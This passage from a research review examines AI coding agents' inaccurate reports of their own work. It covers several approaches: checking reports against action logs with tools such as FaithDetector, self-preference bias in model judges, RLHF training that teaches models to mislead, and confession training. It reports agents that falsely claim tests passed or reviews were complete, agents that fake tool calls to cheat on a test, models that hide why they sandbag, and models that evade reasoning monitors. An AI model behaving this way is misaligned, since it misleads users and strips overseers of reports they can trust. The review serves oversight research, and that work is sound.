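| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints that an agent misreported its actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | 10.3% |
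| Wang and colleagues | Final reports contradicted by the records | 61 reports | 14.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Responses that hid or denied a gap in the review | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |

These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be averaged or ranked. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, and it misses every false report that a developer believed.

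Tang and colleagues also found that, between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell while the share of problems involving inaccurate self-reports rose. The share may have risen because other problems declined faster, rather than because false reports became more common. Part of the rise may also be due to an increase in command-line sessions late in the period, since inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of problems in those sessions (26.66%) than in code-editor sessions (20.36%). Within each group, the share still rose, but the trend was not statistically significant.

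Agents seldom corrected themselves. Only 1,504 of the problems had a visible resolution, and agents fixed 91.49% of those after the developer objected and 2.99% unprompted. If a developer accepts a false report without comment, the agent is therefore unlikely to correct it later.

The two studies of real sessions overlap. SWE-chat supplied part of the data for Tang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 challenged claims by starting from that earlier study's labels. Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, so its results mainly describe one company's models.

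The experiment by Smyth and colleagues avoids two of these limits because it covered 12 models from several companies and did not depend on a user noticing anything. Agents had to review documents or code short enough to process at once, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that it had skipped files. For every model, more than half of the incomplete reviews were misleading in one of these ways.

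The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it may be less common in everyday use. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the records contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which an agent claimed to have finished, but none of the 21 in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such admissions, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. But an overseer has good reason to trust a report of failure more than a report of success. Similarly, in Hong and Kacorri's grocery test, participants' objections were much more reliable than their acceptances.

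The agents that these coding agents modified could also misreport their own work. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, the modified agent reported at least one outcome that its records contradicted. A customer could therefore get an inaccurate report from the coding agent and later get more from the agent it delivered.

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often these failures happen, because people tend to post about striking ones. Mittal and colleagues tested this by asking 73 experienced users which of 23 types of failure they had encountered. The number of users who had encountered each type was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. One participant now reads the diff before accepting changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

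### Why the action log is useful evidence

When a coding agent opens a file or runs a command, the software around it records the action in a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the agent writes its report but not the log. If the agent wrongly reports that it ran the tests, the log will still contain no test run, so it can provide an independent check on the report.

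For example, one agent reported "All tests pass," but the log showed that it had only read files and searched the tests, without running any. Another reported creating a numbered request to merge its changes, but the log contained no command that would have created one. The blind programmer whose Copilot message list wrongly reported a successful run had similar evidence in his terminal.

The log also contains much that the report leaves out. Across SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some shortening is desirable, since few people want to hear 59 actions read aloud. But the log is text, so a screen reader user can search it for the command that runs the tests without listening to the rest.

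Comparing the report with the agent's original plan is a much weaker check. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A report that matches the plan a developer approved may therefore still be wrong about what the agent did. The measure is crude, because the researchers compared only six broad kinds of action.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

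Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to compare reports with logs automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the relevant earlier conversation and actions, but not any later objection from the user. The tool identifies the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons.

The tool uses the four types of error to guide its comparison. If an agent claims a feature is complete, the tool looks for unfinished required parts. If the agent cites a test, the tool checks what the test showed and whether it applied to the right version. If the agent names a cause, the tool looks for evidence that rules out other explanations.

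For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, out of 484 unfaithful claims | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
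| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines the share of errors that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so both kinds count equally even though faithful claims are more common. About a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. The share of unfaithful reports was higher because a report counts as unfaithful if it contains even one unfaithful claim.

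In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list that loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, which the baseline missed. In another case, FaithDetector raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed.

A model can accept a false claim even when it has the relevant record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99, it found support in the log for 67%, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36%. The FaithDetector baseline made the same kind of error, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

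FaithDetector's score calls for some caution because the same team developed the tool and labelled the test reports. They acknowledge that the labels and the tool may share errors, and they did not test which part of their procedure produced the improvement. Even at the measured rate, a developer who relied on the tool alone would miss about one unfaithful claim in eight.

### When the log is silent

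The test excluded claims that the records could not settle. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why a checker needs a third verdict for such cases, in addition to "supported" and "contradicted". In an invented example, a company states that a person approves every email its agent sends externally. Company policy requires a separate authorization server to record each approval. If a mail server shows that an email went out and the complete approval record contains no approval for it, that single email contradicts the company's statement. If the approval record for that hour is missing, the checker cannot decide.

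Proving the company's statement true takes more evidence, because the checker needs a record of every email. The checker cannot tell from the agent's log alone whether it is complete, since an unrecorded event leaves no trace there. Digital signatures can reveal altered entries but not entries that were never made. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail server that every outgoing email must pass through.

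*ClaimReceipt* (2026) adds that the people running an evaluation should commit to which records they will keep, so that a missing one can be noticed. If the evidence is still insufficient, the checker should abstain. A developer would then leave the claim open and run a new test rather than treat the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation.

A log entry can also record an action without establishing its result. In one run by Wang and colleagues, a delivered agent reported that it had applied a change exactly once, and its log marked the operation as completed, but the change had never reached the local files. Similarly, a log can show that an assistant moved a table in a blind user's letter, but not whether the table now runs off the page, so the user would still need someone or something to examine the page.

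A log that the agent can alter is not independent either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into agents that hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A voting machine that both prints the ballot and reads it aloud poses a similar problem. The agent's operator needs to store the log where the agent cannot change it.

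### False reports without intent to deceive

An agent can give an unfaithful report without intending to deceive. Yang and colleagues label claims by comparing them with the records, and Smyth and colleagues chose a test that requires no judgement about intent. The agent in the database case may have treated its edit as sufficient without checking what the routine did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that agents in their unsupported cases may have believed they had reached the result they reported.

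Training could produce such reports without giving a model any aim to mislead. If the people or programs grading an agent see only a convincing final report, they may reward a claim of success whether or not the agent did the work. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still reported 48.4% of their incomplete reviews as complete.

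Whether a false claim is careless or deliberate still matters when an overseer chooses a check, because known-answer questions do not test honesty. Comparing the report with a protected log can expose either kind of false claim if the log contains the relevant event.

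## When the same model makes the change and describes it

A developer can compare an agent's report with a log, but asking the agent whether the job went well is much quicker. Six of the programmers in the Copilot study asked Copilot about its own output, and the letter writer does the same if she asks her assistant whether the table it moved still fits on the page.

The people who describe things to blind users usually had no part in making them, so accessibility might seem to avoid self-grading. The person who describes a film did not shoot it, and a sister who reads out a label did not print it. Even an AI app that describes a user's photograph is describing someone else's work.

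The change and the check are no longer separate when a blind user asks the same AI to make a change and then confirm it. Blind users in the spreadsheet study did this, and it will probably become more common as people use AI to edit as well as to describe. Users may not know whether the same model is doing both. An assistant may pass an image edit to a separate model, as EditScribe did, and two apps with different names may run on the same model. Be My AI has used an OpenAI model, so anyone who used it to check ChatGPT's work may have relied on a model closely related to the one that did the work.

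### Three reasons for a false confirmation

Suppose the assistant moves the table so that its last column runs off the page, then replies that the layout is fine. This could have at least three explanations.

The model may be unable to detect the fault, perhaps because it works from the text of the file and never receives an image of the page. It would then miss the same fault in anyone's letter. Or it may show self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, and would have reported the fault in someone else's letter. Or training may have shaped the report to win approval. People like to hear that a job is done, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to tell them so.

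The letter writer hears the same reply in each case, but the remedies differ.

| Cause of the false report | Same model, new session | Different model | Evidence from outside the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Little help | Helps if the second model does not share it | Helps if the evidence covers the fault |
| Favouritism | Helps, though the model may still recognise its own style | Usually helps, less so with a related model | Helps |
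| Report shaped to win approval | Helps a little, since the new session has no finished job to defend | Helps somewhat, but other developers also train on approval | Helps |

Outside evidence, such as a terminal message, a test result or a measurement of the table's width, helps with all three causes because no model writes it. But the evidence has to be relevant to the fault. For example, a successful spelling check doesn't show whether the margin is right.

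### Another person, another model or a new chat

The most independent description of a change comes from another person who inspects the work directly. A different model, preferably from a different developer, is the next most independent source, followed by the same model in a new session and then the same model in the session where it made the change. A more independent description isn't necessarily more accurate, since a hurried colleague may miss more than a careful model does. A colleague who reads only the assistant's summary adds almost no independence.

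*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the three arrangements that use models. It tested them on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Claude's F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, was 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new session and 27.1% in the original session. The difference was not statistically significant.

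In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review in the same session scored 21.7%, significantly below a review in a new session. Song had found earlier that repeated rounds of review raised the number of false alarms by 62% without catching more errors. A blind user who keeps asking "Are you sure?" in one chat may therefore have more false alarms to investigate without finding more real errors.

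GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, did not score significantly higher than Claude did in a new session, but it found partly different errors. One review by each model together caught 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude in new sessions caught 64. The correlation formula given earlier would predict an advantage like this if the two models' misses were less closely related. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work, so a weak model's review can add little even when it is independent.

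The experiment has some weaknesses. Song worked alone and could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews. The new sessions also lacked the original request, so they differed from the first session in two ways. The most important weakness for self-grading is that the errors were planted. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands something will probably still misunderstand it during the review, and planted errors do not test for that.

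Different models can share misunderstandings too. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues that compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were more closely correlated, so as models improve, a second model may be less likely to catch the mistakes the first still makes.

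### What changes in a new session

A new session does much more to reduce favouritism. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge the same piece of work, shown either as the model's own earlier reply in the conversation or as something a user presented in a new conversation. The judge and the work were the same in both cases, so a blind spot cannot explain any difference between the ratings.

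In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated how likely each fix was to be correct. Automated tests showed which fixes worked. When a user presented the fixes in a new conversation, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen working fix had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own previous reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply.

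Most of the change came from higher ratings for bad work. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a fix that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

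The effect was much weaker when another model or a person had written the work in the "own reply" position. Developers who test a self-checking system on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use. Song's experiment may also overestimate this, since the planted errors were not Claude's own.

Starting a new chat takes little effort, and most blind users can do it without help. The letter writer could upload the old and new files and ask what differs between them, without mentioning that an AI made the change. The new chat would lack the context of the original session, which may contain a failed command or an abandoned attempt that can't be detected from the finished file. It therefore makes sense to ask what went wrong in the original session and to use the new chat to check whether the result is good.

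### How researchers measure self-preference

In the best-known early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models judged news summaries. The models could recognise their own summaries and tended to prefer them. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it tended to prefer them.

A model that prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased, because a strong model should usually prefer its own answers to a weak model's. Later researchers therefore looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. Even in these cases, a wrong choice may not be due to bias. A model that failed a question probably finds it hard, and a judge that is unsure which answer is better will sometimes pick the wrong one, whoever wrote it.

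Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, deal with this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s*(own) is the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over a better one, and *s*(other) is the probability that it votes for another model's inferior answer over the same better one, then the self-preference is

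Δ = *s*(own) − *s*(other).

On reading-comprehension questions, a small Llama 3.1 model gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning. This was 7.6 percentage points lower than the chance it gave other models' wrong answers, so it doesn't show a bias towards its own. Gemma 2, judging open-ended answers, gave its own inferior ones a 43.5% chance, and 22.9 points of that remained after correcting for how it judged other models' answers.

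When Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to four earlier sets of experiments, including the one on news summaries, about half of the results stayed statistically significant. They also attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, but their abstract gives the same figure for a different quantity, so the share of results that stayed significant is safer to rely on. Most of the models they tested are several generations old.

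### Why the 2026 studies disagree

Some of the disagreement probably arises because a shared blind spot can look like favouritism. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers satisfied each item on a checklist. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

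Most ratios were only slightly above 1 when the items were simple instructions such as using no commas, and the difference was statistically significant for just two judges. GPT-5's ratio was 20 when the items were software tests and the judge had to predict whether a program would pass. GPT-5 judged 97% of the items correctly, so it seldom passed others' failures by mistake, and even a modest number of mistakes about its own failures would produce a large ratio.

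GPT-5 may have graded its own faulty solutions as correct because it misread the programming problem in the same way when writing and grading, rather than because it favoured itself. Pombal and colleagues controlled for item difficulty and judge quality, but neither control would remove a misunderstanding peculiar to one model. An overseer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because running the test would expose the failure in either case.

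The same difficulty affects the study closest to accessibility. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that can interpret images write one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures, then score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models still scored their own captions higher than expected. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave one of its own captions an unusually high score even though the caption mentioned something not in the picture.

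A blind user who asks the model that wrote a caption to confirm it should therefore expect an overly favourable answer. The study does not show whether the model favours its own caption or misreads the picture twice. A new chat might fix the favouritism but not the misreading. Koyama and colleagues also found that some related models favoured one another, so a second app built on a related model is a weaker check than one built on a model from an unrelated developer.

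Subjective tasks leave more room for bias. On a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points and affected items about communication more than items about accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, judging its own answers slightly less leniently than those of unrelated models. Combining the verdicts of judges from five model families reduced the bias on the simple instructions but did not eliminate it.

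In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of answers that two other models had rated as almost equally good. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often more biased toward their own answers. Having the judge compare the answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The letter writer could apply this by asking whether each column lies inside the margins instead of whether the page looks right.

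Labels can also create a bias where there was none. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's choices without knowing whose they were. Several scored their own choices higher, but mostly because some models made better choices or because two judges barely distinguished good choices from bad ones. After the researchers allowed for both, no self-preference remained.

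They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a set of choices was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. On a seven-point scale, the judges gave about 4.9 to choices labelled as their own and about 4.5 to the others, regardless of who had made them. The labels raised scores for work presented as the judge's own and lowered them for work presented as another model's.

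Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it had written something made little difference. The two results can be reconciled. A label has more influence on judgments of a story idea's originality, which is largely a matter of taste, than on judgments of whether a software fix works, which is a matter of fact. Chae and colleagues also compared "own" with "another model", so their result combines the effects of both labels. In either case, a user who wants a candid opinion gains nothing by telling the model that the work is its own.

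Self-preference seems weakest when the model doesn't have to find the fault itself. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had models write texts that broke a simple instruction, for example by leaving out a required word. Ordinary software confirmed that each text had the fault and that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the text then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

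Across 85 comparisons, the original writers rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Guey and Bougault say they cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. They used mid-tier models because the best ones made too few mistakes. Still, accepting a correction is much easier than finding a fault without help. If a sighted colleague tells the letter writer that the last column is cut off, she can probably tell the assistant that made the change without worrying that it will defend its work.

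Other biases can matter more than self-preference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged news summaries. But the four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons they decided. When the summaries were nearly equal in length, their order became important, and one judge's choice changed with the order in up to 53% of pairs. Someone who asks a model to choose between two change summaries should ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

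### Training that rewards persuasion

A model with no preference for its own work can still give misleading reports if its training rewarded answers that people found convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method for training models to produce answers people rate highly.

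People had three to ten minutes per item to judge whether answers from models before and after this training were correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The trained models were better at selecting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer, and at writing faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

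As suggested earlier for coding agents' false reports, the likely explanation is that the model is not penalized for faults the grader cannot notice. The models are now old, but a blind user's ratings could still leave such faults unpenalized if she approves image descriptions that sound complete and she cannot tell when they are wrong.

A new session offers little protection, because the tendency comes from the model's training and not from the conversation. A different model may have learned the same tendency from similar training. It is therefore more useful to ask for something checkable, such as the command the agent ran and its exact output, than for a judgement on how well the work went.

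### Confessions

OpenAI has tried changing the reward instead. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then requests a second report, called a confession. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

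During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If the model being trained cheated on a test, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it. It therefore has no reason to make the confession match a false claim in its answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to reward honest confessions even if the judge is imperfect. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. When the model later writes its confession, a denial may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But an admission is easy to support, because the model can point to the exact trick, and the judge can check one specific claim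 more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If an honest admission convinces the judge more than half the time, it receives more reward on average than a denial.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge often accepted the labels. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

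In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 trained this way broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have hidden about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. An overseer therefore cannot judge from the 4.4% alone how far to trust a confession that reports no problems.

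According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognise its mistake. Confessions can thus correct a report shaped to win approval, but they do little about mistakes the model does not notice. An assistant that never received an image of the page cannot confess that the table runs off it. It could, however, list among its uncertainties that it had not checked the printed layout, which would tell the letter writer where she needs other evidence.

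In confessions, the same model reports on its own work in the same session, which is the least independent arrangement. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the model still has access to the internal processing that produced its answer, including any it did not write out, while a new session does not. It is unknown whether this access makes confessions more accurate. They hope to test this by comparing confessions about a model's own work with confessions about another model's work.

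Their follow-up used an improved version of the training. When models had behaved badly, the trained ones were generally more likely to say plainly that they had broken an instruction. Results got worse in one test, where the model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but an overseer would also want to know why the model gave wrong answers.

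The fixed format also limits confessions, since a model may answer honestly about the instructions it lists but leave out a problem that no instruction covers. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When a second model looked for signs of various influences on an answer, it often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession helped in some tests. They recommend using both.

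*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the reporting from the work in a different way, by training an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does its job. Confession training adjusts the weights the model uses for everything else, which could in principle make the model worse at its main task. The adapter still relies on the main model underneath, so it is less independent than an unrelated model would be.

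### What the 2026 system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, and recent ones include results on honest reporting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a test from Anthropic's June card for Fable 5, in which 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

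These results suggest that developers can greatly reduce false reports when they measure and train against them. The previous section described much higher error rates in deployed agents' reports, but the two sets of results don't conflict, because the tests, models and definitions all differ. Honesty in one setting also may not carry over to another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When the business using the model instructed it to assert something false, it more often complied if it judged the harm to be low. A blind customer using a shop's assistant could not know that such an instruction existed.

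Reading a model's reasoning might reveal this, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic likewise rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

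OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model can therefore behave better overall while its account of its own reasoning becomes less useful for checking its behavior. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.
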